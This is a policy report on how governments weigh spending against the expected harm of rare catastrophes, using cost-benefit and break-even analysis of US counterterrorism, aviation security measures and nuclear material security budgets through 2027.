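# How governments have funded rare catastrophic threats, and what this means for spending on AI risk

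## How to compare a budget with the harm it is meant to prevent

Rare catastrophic threats are unlikely to strike in any one year but could kill thousands of people, or in the worst cases billions. Since 2001 governments have funded efforts to stop terrorists, guard nuclear materials, prepare for pandemics and search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. More recently some have begun to fund work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Spending varies enormously between threats and does not follow estimates of how much harm each is likely to do.

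Terrorism is the best-known case. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that by 2009 American federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than in 2001. In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Islamist extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, compared with about 320 Americans a year who drowned in bathtubs.

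Those figures do not show that the money was wasted. Deaths may have been few because the spending worked, or because the attack that governments most fear did not happen in the few years covered. A fair comparison requires estimating how much harm to expect without the programme and how much of that harm the programme prevents.

### Expected loss and the value of a statistical life

Expected loss is the probability of an event in a year multiplied by the harm it would do, in deaths or in money. If the event could vary in size, the analyst multiplies the harm at each size by the probability of that size and adds the results. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending, prescribes this method in its *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992). Agencies may also show a worst-case estimate, but they must explain why. The circular covers the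 analyses that agencies send to OMB to support their proposals, but no rule requires a budget to pass a cost-benefit test.

Agencies compare deaths with dollars by using the value of a statistical life, the sum a government assigns to preventing one death. Analysts estimate it by scaling up what people pay for small cuts in risk. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

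In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by what the victim would have gone on to earn, which left out most of what a family loses when someone dies. Agencies now infer the value mainly from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones, and after economists adjust for other differences between jobs, the extra pay indicates how much workers want for taking on extra risk. The method works only if workers have a fair idea of the risks they run. DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains how the Department of Transportation arrived at its figure. The department found fifteen wage studies that used a federal census of deaths at work and set six aside, including one with an implausible result of $36 million per life. The other nine averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars.

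The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, now gives $14.2 million for 2025. The health department's central value is almost the same, at $14.1 million in 2025 dollars, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). Agencies under presidents of both parties have worked this way for decades, although The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) warned that recent executive branch decisions were putting that bipartisan agreement at risk.

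The Department of Transportation assumes that people will pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk, but it accepts that this stops being true once the payment takes a large share of a person's income. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death usually cannot pay $1 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance. This limit depends on the change in each person's risk, not the size of the disaster, so the assumption can still hold for a very deadly but very unlikely event.

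### The break-even calculation

Agencies often have no good estimate of how much a programme would lower a risk. Break-even analysis gets around this by working out how much risk the programme would have to remove for its benefits to equal its cost:

required cut in risk = programme cost ÷ expected loss without the programme

A hypothetical threat with a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, or $10 billion at $10 million per death. A programme that costs $2 billion a year breaks even if it removes a fifth of the risk. Officials can then ask specialists whether the programme could plausibly cut the risk by a fifth, which is easier to judge than the exact size of the cut.

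The risk reduction needed to justify the programme depends on the inputs. It is 30% with the health department's low value for a life and 9% with its high value. Counting the economic damage as well as the deaths would lower it further. OMB also asks for a supplementary calculation that adds 25 cents to every dollar of public spending, because taxes distort the economy, and this raises the required reduction from 20% to 25%. The probability matters most. If the yearly chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and the $2 billion programme would cost more than it saved even if it eliminated the threat.

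The result also depends on whose deaths are counted. OMB tells agencies to concentrate on benefits to people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately. If the 100,000 victims were spread evenly over the world's population, only about 4,000 would be American, and the expected loss to the United States would be 40 deaths a year, worth $400 million. The programme would then fail the test if it were applied only to American deaths, even though it would pass easily with deaths worldwide included.

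### Why equal threats can deserve unequal budgets

A budget should depend on marginal benefit, which is the harm prevented by the next dollar spent. Governments should therefore not divide their money in proportion to expected loss, because expected loss measures the size of a problem and not how much more spending would reduce it.

Suppose the invented threat responds to spending like this:

| Yearly spending | Share of the risk removed | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per dollar |
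|---|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | 30% | $3 billion | $6.00 |
| Next $500 million | 8% | $800 million | $1.60 |
| Last $1 billion | 2% | $200 million | $0.20 |
| All $2 billion | 40% | $4 billion | $2.00 |

The $2 billion programme removes 40% of the risk and returns an average of two dollars for every dollar spent, but half the money goes to measures that return only twenty cents per dollar. A government that looked only at the average would keep the whole budget or add to it, when it would do better to spend only about $1 billion.

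A second threat might also have an expected loss of $10 billion, but nobody yet knows how to prevent it, so $2 billion would remove only 2% of the risk. It would justify much less spending on protection than the first threat, and perhaps a modest sum for research into better methods. There can be a stronger case for spending on a much smaller threat than on either of these. If its expected loss is $100 million a year and a $10 million programme would halve it, each dollar prevents five dollars of harm.

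Returns usually fall this way because sensible governments do the cheap things first. Mueller and Stewart give the example of a dangerous bend in a road, where the authorities put up warning signs before they consider rebuilding the highway. This is also a reason not to judge a new programme by the record of an old one. Under OMB's circular, agencies count only incremental benefits, those that would not have happened anyway.

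### Why the harm from rare events is hard to estimate

The probability is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 61% chance of not happening in fifty years. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the figure is 95%. Fifty years without the event are therefore poor evidence of which probability is right, even though the expected loss is ten times larger at 1%.

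Losses from many of these threats also have heavy tails, which means that most of the expected harm comes from the few worst events. Mueller and Stewart treat $100 million as a high estimate of the damage from a small successful terrorist attack. They put the cost of the September 2001 attacks at $200 billion, and that of a nuclear explosion in the middle of New York at up to $5 trillion, as much as 50,000 small attacks. An analyst who averages losses over a period with no very large event will probably underestimate the threat, and one who uses a short period that happens to include such an event may greatly overestimate it.

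When the probability is this uncertain, it can help to solve the break-even formula for the probability. Mueller and Stewart did this for the extra $75 billion a year, on the generous assumption that it removed 45% of the original risk. The spending would break even if, without it, terrorists would have carried out 1,667 attacks a year that each caused $100 million in losses, or set off one nuclear bomb in a crowded city every thirty years. The first rate is absurd but the second is at least arguable, so whether the whole budget is justified depends on a type of attack that has never happened. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack that much should pay for measures specifically against nuclear terrorism, not for tens of billions of dollars of general protection.

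Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of a threat from market prices, and OMB suggests insurance payments as one source. Mueller and Stewart tried this with terrorism insurance. In 2009 the typical premium on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. This estimate is probably too low, because the federal government had promised to share the insurers' losses.

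The largest catastrophes have no insurance prices or past cases from which to estimate their probability. No event has ever killed five billion people, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on such risks. Analysts have to use near misses, statistical models that extrapolate from smaller disasters, and trends in technology. In practice they rely heavily on expert judgement, and the experts disagree. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over the next hundred years, while participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave 11% for a thermonuclear war before 2070. Martin Hellman estimates the chance of a war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at 0.02%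 to 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range. Answers can also change with the wording of the question, as they did in one survey of machine-learning researchers.

Shulman and Thornley argue that such numbers need not be accurate to be useful, because it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low level. That is reasonable when all the estimates are well above the break-even point. In the invented example, if specialists agree that the programme would remove a fifth of the risk, the break-even point is a yearly probability of 1%. The programme would then be worth its cost even if estimates of that probability ranged from 2% to 10%. If they ranged from 0.2% to 5%, whether it was worth funding would depend on which estimate was right.

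### Harm that lies in the future

Some protection takes many years to produce benefits. To compare benefits that arrive at different times, economists discount them, counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one. At a discount rate of 7%, preventing $10 billion of harm thirty years from now is worth about $1.3 billion today; at 2% it is worth about $5.5 billion. Discounting therefore hardly affects the estimated value of a guard who prevents an attack this year, but it greatly reduces that of research that may take decades to produce results. OMB's base rate for public investment, set in a 1992 circular, is 7% after inflation, roughly what private investment then earned before tax. OMB replaced that circular in 2023 but restored the 1992 text in 2025 (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The 2023 version of its separate circular on regulations set a default rate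 of 2%, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). OMB (2026) also publishes lower rates, from 1.1% to 2.0% after inflation, but agencies may not use them for cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

### What a budget figure counts

Even the cost side of the comparison can be unclear, because one programme can have several budgets in the same year. In the United States, the president normally starts the process with a request to Congress for a sum. Congress may pass an authorization, a law that permits a programme and may name a spending level but supplies no money. The money comes from an appropriation, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends. After an emergency, Congress may vote a supplemental appropriation, which is extra money outside the yearly budget. Agencies then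 sign contracts and pay the bills, sometimes years later.

A hypothetical programme might have a request of $150 million, an authorization of $300 million, an appropriation of $120 million and actual spending of $90 million, all for the same fiscal year. Advocates can cite the authorization as proof of commitment even though the legislature appropriated less than half of it. Supplemental appropriations can make a threat look well funded on a ten-year average even when nearly all the money came in the two years after a disaster.

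Totals also depend on which costs the analyst counts. Federal spending on homeland security rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009, an increase of about $50 billion in 2010 dollars. Mueller and Stewart added $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments, which brought the yearly increase to $75 billion, coincidentally the same as the 2009 federal total. They left out $10 billion a year in spending by private companies, at least $30 billion a year in output lost to security rules, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost $150 billion in 2009.

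## Counterterrorism after 11 September 2001

Nearly 3,000 people died in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States has never worked out exactly what it spent in response. In May 2018, a Stimson Center study group of former budget officials and security analysts, including John Mueller, published the fullest count, *Counterterrorism Spending*. The group counted $2.8 trillion for fiscal years 2002 to 2017, or about 15% of discretionary federal spending. Roughly two-thirds went to wars. The rest, a little under $1 trillion, went almost entirely to protecting the United States itself.

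### Where the money went

The figures below are mostly appropriations, in billions of dollars at the prices of each year.

| | 2001, before the attacks | 2002 | 2008 | 2017 | Total, 2002–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security | 15.9 | 32.9 | 65.0 | 70.5 | 978.5 |
| Defense Department, war and emergency | 0 | 35.0 | 188.7 | 82.4 | 1,702.5 |
| State Department and aid agency, war-related | 0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 20.8 | 137.7 |
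| Other counterterrorism aid | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Total | 16.0 | 68.9 | 259.8 | 174.7 | 2,831.1 |

Congress first funded the wars through supplemental appropriations. Emergency defence funds came to $35 billion in fiscal 2002, the first budget year after the attacks, and war funding then rose until 2008, when troop levels in Iraq and Afghanistan were high. Presidents later requested the money in their yearly budgets as "overseas contingency operations". In 2011 Congress capped ordinary spending but exempted war funds, so Congress and the Obama administration could avoid the caps by moving ordinary military costs into the war accounts. The Stimson Center group found $107 billion of defence money in those accounts that was unrelated to the wars.

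The count also omits about $8 billion a year from the ordinary budget of the Special Operations Command, most classified spending, all state and city spending, and the cost of long-term care for wounded veterans. The group warned that its total could be too high or too low.

Whether the wars belong in the total is also debatable. The Bush administration cited weapons of mass destruction to justify invading Iraq, and both wars became much broader campaigns against insurgents. The $978.5 billion for homeland security, about $61 billion a year, is the better figure to compare with spending on pandemics or asteroids, because it paid for measures to detect, prevent and respond to terrorist attacks inside the United States.

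Homeland security funding doubled in a year and peaked at $74 billion in 2009. The Stimson group's starting figure of $15.9 billion is for the budget before the attacks, which may be why it is lower than the $20.1 billion that Mueller and Stewart gave for 2001. Much of the first budget of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was existing money rather than growth. OMB estimated in 2003 that the department inherited $38.3 billion and about 182,000 full-time jobs from ten older agencies. From 2002 to 2017 it received 51% of all homeland security funds and spent two-thirds of its share on aviation and border security. The Defense Department received another 24%, mostly to guard its bases and installations. OMB let each agency decide which of its programmes qualified as homeland security, and agencies sometimes relabelled existing work as counterterrorism because it was a priority.

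No comparable official figure exists for 2025 or 2026. In 2017 Congress replaced the yearly report on homeland security spending across the government with one on cybersecurity. OMB published its last count with the president's budget request for fiscal 2017, so the $70.5 billion for that year was presumably the amount requested, not the amount Congress appropriated. Anyone can still look up appropriations for single programmes, such as the air marshals. DHS's total budget is a poor substitute for the old count, because the department also handles natural disasters and because other departments received almost half of the homeland security money.

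### How many attacks the spending would have to prevent

Mueller and Stewart's break-even test of the extra $75 billion a year rests on one formula. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, defined the benefit as the product of three quantities:

yearly benefit = attacks per year without the spending × loss per attack × share of the risk removed

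Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the number of attacks needed to justify the spending. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) calculates this number for six kinds of attack, some real and some imagined.

The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people and injured hundreds. It also closed businesses and kept travellers away during a manhunt that lasted nearly four days. Boston produces close to $1 billion of goods and services a day, so even a 5% or 10% drop in activity is expensive, and one estimate puts the total loss at about $500 million. The September 2001 attacks caused $200 billion in losses, of which $20 billion represents the lives lost and $30 billion the physical damage. Most of the rest is lost economic output.

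The share of the risk removed is a guess, and they tried to make it a generous one. Older security measures, together with a public that had become much more watchful, would remove 45% of the risk at no extra cost to the government. Passengers and crew, after all, stopped both the "shoe bomber" of 2001 and the "underwear bomber" of 2009. Mueller and Stewart then credited the new spending with a further 50%, which leaves only 5% of the original risk. (Their 2011 version had these two shares as 50% and 45%.)

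The last step is a division. Spending that removes half the risk saves $250 million for every Boston-sized attack that would otherwise have taken place, and $75 billion divided by $250 million is 300. The same sum for other attacks gives these break-even rates:

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed if there were no counterterrorism at all |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year |
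| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a major port | $1 trillion | 3 every 20 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase had not been worth its cost. The same method gives a much more favorable result for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which spent nearly $3 billion a year on counterterrorism around 2013. If its work removed 90% of the risk, the FBI would justify that budget by stopping about six attacks the size of the Boston Marathon bombing each year, or one the size of the September 2001 attacks every sixty years. They accept that some people will find the latter rate plausible.

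Another version of the test counts only deaths. In *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2022), a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mueller valued each life at $15 million and calculated that domestic counterterrorism spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Since the 2001 attacks, Islamist extremists had killed about five people a year in the United States, and far-right and racist terrorists another seven or eight. An earlier Cato Institute calculation, based on the Stimson Center's homeland security total, found that spending from 2002 to 2017 would have had to prevent 4,077 deaths a year. Terrorists of every kind killed 172 people in the United States in total over those sixteen years.

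The $15 million comes from a study for DHS that concluded that preventing a death from terrorism was worth about twice as much as preventing an ordinary one, so it already includes an allowance for dread. The ordinary value has since risen to about $14 million. Doubling that would reduce the 4,800 to roughly 2,500 if spending had stayed the same.

Counting only deaths also makes the spending look worse than it should. A toll of 4,800 a year equals more than one and a half repeats of September 2001 every year, but Mueller wrote in the same chapter that preventing one such attack about every three years would justify the spending. The second figure is lower because it includes damage to property and the economy, which made up nine-tenths of the loss in 2001. With those losses included, the break-even point for attacks of that kind is nearer 1,000 deaths a year, which is still about eighty times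 the number of people terrorists actually killed.

For contrast, Mueller and Stewart applied the method to the Los Angeles police, as the economics blog Conversable Economist reported in 2014. The force cost $1.3 billion a year and would break even by saving about 185 lives a year, valued at $7 million each. The city had some 300 murders a year and about as many road deaths, and both numbers would plausibly be much higher without the police.

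### Cockpit doors and air marshals

A budget that fails as a whole may still contain measures worth funding. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) compares two measures meant to stop hijackers from flying an airliner into a building. One is the hardened cockpit door, which airlines had to fit to more than 6,000 aircraft by April 2003. The other is the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers in plain clothes on selected flights.

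Stewart and Mueller assumed that without new security, an attack like that of September 2001 would happen once every ten years, causing 300 deaths a year on average. They assumed that checks before boarding would remove half of that risk, and they divided the other half equally between resistance by passengers and crew, the cockpit doors, and the air marshals, or 16.67% of the original risk each. But marshals can act only on flights that carry them. Outside estimates put this at under 5% of flights, though Stewart and Mueller used 10% because the service favours flights it considers risky. This reduced the marshals' share to 1.67%.

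On these assumptions, the doors save 50 lives a year and the marshals save five. The doors cost about $40 million a year, including the extra fuel to carry them, or $800,000 per life saved. The marshals cost about $900 million a year, of which $719 million was in the fiscal 2007 budget and most of the rest was first-class seats that airlines could not sell. This comes to $180 million per life saved.

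No data support the equal split or the figure of 300 deaths, but the ranking hardly depends on them. If hijackings were ten times rarer, both costs per life saved would be ten times higher and the doors would still be 225 times cheaper. That ratio comes from two facts that are much easier to check, that the marshals cost over twenty times as much as the doors and that they are absent from at least nine flights in ten. The doors would cost less than $10 million per life saved even if they removed only 1.4% of the risk. If the marshals were the only defence that worked, they would still cost $30 million per life saved.

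The first study left out economic losses. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) included them, assuming a loss of $50 billion for each airliner that hijackers crashed into a building. It also treated security as a series of layers, each with some chance of stopping a plot. Eleven checks before boarding, each with a 10% chance, would together stop 69% of plots. Adding the cockpit door, the crew, the passengers and the occasional police officer on board raised this to 93%, so any further measure could stop at most the remaining 7%.

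Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year by 2011, reduced the risk by about one more percentage point. They would pay for themselves only if there were more than two successful hijackings of this kind every year without them. Stewart and Mueller's best estimate of the reduction was lower, at 0.6 of a point, which would require four. Pilots who volunteer to carry guns cost $22 million a year and reduced the risk by two points, enough to break even at one hijacking every 45 years. A folding barrier that blocks the aisle when a pilot has to open the cockpit door would cost $13.5 million a year across the American fleet. It would reduce the risk by five points and break even at one hijacking every 200 years.

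Stewart and Mueller then tested a different mix, with barriers on every aircraft, twice the money for armed pilots and a quarter of the money for marshals. This reduced risk by 5.8 percentage points. Keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million a year and increase the reduction to 5.9 points.

Roderick Allison, who directed the air marshals, told The Daily Signal that they were a force the government could deploy very quickly against threats to aviation. Stewart and Mueller grant that this flexibility has some value. Their model covers only one kind of attack and assumes that removing one layer of security does not weaken the others. Details of the marshals' work are secret, so outsiders cannot check how often they deter anyone. Their arrests are public, however, and by the time of the 2013 study they had made several dozen, none connected with terrorism.

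### The case for the spending

Defenders of the budget can reply that terrorism has killed few Americans because the government spent so much to stop it. Mueller and Stewart looked for attacks that the money might have prevented. They counted 54 cases in the twelve years after September 2001 in which Islamist extremists planned or carried out violence in the United States. Those extremists killed 19 people, 16 of them with guns. Some plotters hoped to topple skyscrapers or the Brooklyn Bridge, but few of the plots looked capable of causing even $500 million in damage.

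Officials have often suggested that there were worse plots they could not disclose, but when Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked them for examples, even in general terms, she received none. The police jailed some suspects briefly on minor charges, and none of those later released in the United States appears to have plotted terrorism afterwards. Britain, Canada and Australia spent proportionately much less than half as much as the United States on homeland security, although Mueller and Stewart thought that Britain faced a greater threat than the United States did.

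This is good evidence that the spending did not prevent hundreds of Boston-sized bombings a year. It is weaker evidence about large attacks, because the plotters the police caught may have been the least capable. The chief planner of the 2001 attacks said his greatest difficulty had been getting his men into the country, so tighter borders may have kept out others like them. Twenty years without another such attack are also weak evidence about events this rare. But preventing large attacks would justify the whole increase only if the new measures had stopped seven or eight repeats of September 2001 in two decades, and no other terrorist attack in history has done even a tenth as much damage. The argument can justify the FBI's budget, and perhaps some of the border controls, but nowhere near $75 billion a year.

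Some analysts object to the method itself because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can study the defences and attack somewhere else, so past frequencies may be a poor guide. Stewart and Mueller answer that most terrorists are less clever than these analysts assume. The political scientist Michael Kenney interviewed dozens of officials in Spain and Britain and found that Islamist militants there planned poorly and learned slowly. Stewart and Mueller add that a break-even calculation does not require a forecast of attacks.

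That answer is only partly satisfactory, because the method still needs an estimate of how much risk each measure removes, and attackers can change that amount by adapting. Hijackers who learned that most of the marshals had gone might try something they would not have tried before. On the whole, though, adaptation weakens the case for the existing budget. Guarding one building achieves little if the attacker can walk to the next one, and a country has too many crowded places to guard them all. Detectives and informants follow the attackers, whatever the target.

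Terrorism also frightens people far from the attack, and their fear harms the economy. Mueller and Stewart include much of this harm in the $200 billion figure for September 2001. They doubt that it should be added to the losses from every attack, since the shooting at Fort Hood, a Texas army base, killed 13 people without causing widespread alarm or much economic damage.

Mueller and Stewart's basic calculation leaves out the largest consequence of the 2001 attacks, which was war. If another attack on that scale led to another $1.8 trillion of war spending, the total loss would be about $2 trillion, and the break-even rate would fall from three attacks every four years to about one every thirteen years. They recognise the problem, but reply that governments should guard against overreacting, and that after 2001 the United States paid for both homeland security and the wars. The first point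 is sensible, but a government that expects its successors to overreact still has good reason to prevent the attack. The risk of overreaction is probably the best argument for spending more than their main results would support.

A nuclear or biological attack could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Mueller and Stewart reply that such a fear calls for measures specifically against nuclear terrorism, and this is a strong argument because most of the budget went elsewhere. From 2002 to 2017 only $94 billion of homeland security money, about 10%, went to the category that OMB called "defending against catastrophic threats", which includes biodefence. Border and transport security received $379 billion, and the protection of important buildings and other infrastructure $314 billion. These categories overlap somewhat, since some border inspections could also intercept a nuclear bomb,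 and Mueller and Stewart's range of losses omits biological attacks. Even so, it is hard to see how the danger of a nuclear explosion could justify searching airline passengers or putting barriers around office buildings.

### Grants to states and cities

After 2001, Congress gave federal grants to local police and fire services, which do much of the work of responding to an attack. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the money in the main state programmes, and DHS divided the rest by population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Grant Formulas* (2004). The guarantees to the fifty states alone took up 37.5% of the funds. A state with 0.2% of the country's people would get more than four times its share by population, however likely an attack there was. Only a separate programme for large cities, the Urban Area Security Initiative,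 took threat and risk into account.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, said these grants should not "remain a program for general revenue sharing", as the Congressional Research Service reported. The commission accepted that every state needed a minimum capacity for emergencies but wanted additional money allocated according to risk and vulnerability. The House of Representatives passed a bill to allocate grants by risk, while the Senate preferred to guarantee every state a base amount and divide only the remainder by risk.

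The law Congress passed in 2007 was closer to the Senate's approach. It required DHS to allocate the grants by risk from fiscal 2008 to 2012 but kept a minimum for each state. The minimum was 0.375% of the combined funding for the state and urban programmes in fiscal 2008 and 0.365% in fiscal 2009. This total was larger than the one used before, so the guaranteed amount fell by less than half. The minimum was still in the U.S. Code in January 2026.

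Allocating money by risk helps only if someone can measure the risk. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system that DHS often used to choose which targets to protect. It gave up to 80 points for a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, and added the two. A target that nobody would attack could score 80, while one that terrorists were certain to attack could score 60 if its vulnerability and consequences earned only 40. Calculating expected loss means multiplying likelihood, vulnerability and consequences, which would put the first target's risk at zero.

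### The department's risk analysis

Congress requested an outside review, and a committee of scientists and other specialists spent nearly two years on what became the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The committee judged the department's methods for floods and other natural hazards to be near the state of the art, with extensive data behind them and tests against real events. But it found no terrorism risk analysis good enough to support the department's decisions.

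Several of the faults were basic. DHS often had not documented its methods, so the committee had to guess how some models worked and sometimes could not tell what problem an analysis was meant to solve. Analysts relied on very uncertain numbers, and many ranked risks without estimating how large any of the risks was. A ranking can show that New York is more likely to suffer an attack than Columbus, Ohio, but not whether protecting either city is worth the cost.

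The National Research Council committee accepted the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) general idea of risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequences, but criticised how DHS applied it. The committee recommended that DHS hire more people with expertise in risk, account for how complicated each of the three terms becomes when the danger is a human attacker, and make much more use of social science.

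Scarce data partly explains the difference between floods and terrorism, since floods are frequent and, unlike terrorist attacks, are not planned. But it does not explain why DHS declined to do some analyses that it could easily have done. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for a cost-benefit study of the full-body scanners that the department began installing at airports in 2010, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one. The auditors also asked for a study of a plan to scan every shipping container bound for the United States. DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it "would place significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart thought it would take a few skilled analysts a year at most.

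Mueller and Stewart found no media coverage of the review, although the trade magazine Security Today published a short summary in September 2010. Twelve years later, in his chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller wrote that the department still had not made the kind of open assessment the committee wanted.

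## Securing nuclear materials against theft and terrorism

A terrorist group that wanted a nuclear bomb would have to steal one, persuade a government to hand one over, or obtain the material and build its own. Since 1991 the United States has paid for work in dozens of countries to prevent this. War between nuclear-armed states is probably a larger danger, and governments spend far more on the forces meant to deter it.

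### What the money buys

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. No terrorist group has the reactors or enrichment plants needed to make either, but turning stolen material into a crude bomb is much easier. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) cites a 1977 US government study that concluded a small group with a modest machine shop and no secret documents might be able to build one. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, therefore argues for preventing the theft, since governments know where the material is until someone takes it.

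Much of the nuclear material that could be used in weapons is in military stores, but civilian research reactors also use highly enriched uranium, and in 2006 some of them were protected only by a night watchman and a chain-link fence. In November 2007, two teams of armed men attacked a better-protected site, Pelindaba in South Africa, which held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, according to Bunn's 2008 testimony to a Senate committee, *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*. The attackers did not take any of the uranium.

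Governments can improve security at a site that holds bomb material, or they can remove the material. Engineers can convert a reactor to run on less enriched uranium and then ship the old fuel away. They can also blend highly enriched uranium with ordinary uranium until it is too weak for a weapon. Guarding has to continue for as long as the material exists, whereas removal and conversion permanently end the risk at that site.

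The last defence is to catch smugglers, but Bunn expected little from detectors at borders. Enough uranium for a bomb fits in a briefcase and gives off little radiation, and a smuggler can choose a route without detectors. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* partly supports his view. It reports that most seizures happen in police operations away from official crossings, so the department now prefers to equip police in those areas. This costs about a fifth as much as the large fixed detectors it used to install.

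### From the Nunn-Lugar programme to the end of work with Russia

In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed that the United States help to secure and dismantle them. Many members of Congress disliked giving aid to a former enemy. The law that passed late that year allowed the Defense Department to transfer up to $400 million from its existing funds, which avoided a vote on new foreign aid. The programme began with missiles and warheads, and during the 1990s the Energy Department took over most of the work of protecting uranium and plutonium.

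In January 2001 a task force led by Howard Baker, a former Republican leader of the Senate, and Lloyd Cutler, a Democrat and former White House counsel, reviewed the Energy Department's work in Russia. It called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material the most urgent unmet threat to American security and recommended spending up to $30 billion over eight to ten years. Congress passed no law authorizing or appropriating such a sum. A few months later the new Bush administration requested less for these programmes than Congress had appropriated the year before.

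After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave programs to secure nuclear materials more money than the president had requested, partly through a supplemental appropriation, and their budgets rose over the following years. In 2002, the G8 group of large economies promised up to $20 billion over ten years for similar work, half of it from the United States.

President Obama then tried to get other leaders to act. About fifty countries sent delegations to the Nuclear Security Summits, held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The summits created no binding rules, but leaders came under pressure to arrive with something to announce. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and shipped out the last of it in March 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

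That seizure also ended most of the cooperation with Russia. Late in 2014 the Russian government told American officials that it would stop nearly all the joint work on its nuclear sites, and Congress restricted new spending there. Russia did not attend the 2016 summit, which was the last.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, runs most of this work and also makes American nuclear warheads. The figures below are in millions of dollars at current prices and come from the Energy Department's budget justification and the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

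| | Appropriated, fiscal 2026 | Requested, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding nuclear material and plants abroad | 86 | 61 |
| Removing material | 38 | 69 |
| Converting reactors and supplying uranium | 143 | 118 |
| Detecting smuggling | 181 | 136 |
| Subtotal | 448 | 384 |
| Securing or replacing other radioactive sources | 258 | 193 |
| Research, mostly on detecting foreign weapons work | 809 | 819 |
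| Nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response | 531 | 686 |
| Other | 321 | 308 |
| Whole nonproliferation account | 2,367 | 2,390 |
| Weapons account | 20,378 | 27,441 |

Only about a fifth of the nonproliferation account goes to keeping bomb material out of terrorists' hands. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the reactor budget line also pays for fuel for American reactor companies. The money for radioactive sources is meant to prevent "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives and would kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion.

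The 2027 request would keep total funding about flat, but cut the first four lines by a combined 14% and give more to counterterrorism and emergency response, which include testing advanced AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. The Energy Department says most of the cuts are because Congress appropriated more than the department requested for 2026, so some 2027 projects are already funded.

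In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted for even less, $2.08 billion for the whole account, to "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States". The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill in November. Congress had not agreed on a full-year figure by early December, and agencies were operating at 2026 rates under a stopgap law that runs to 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026).

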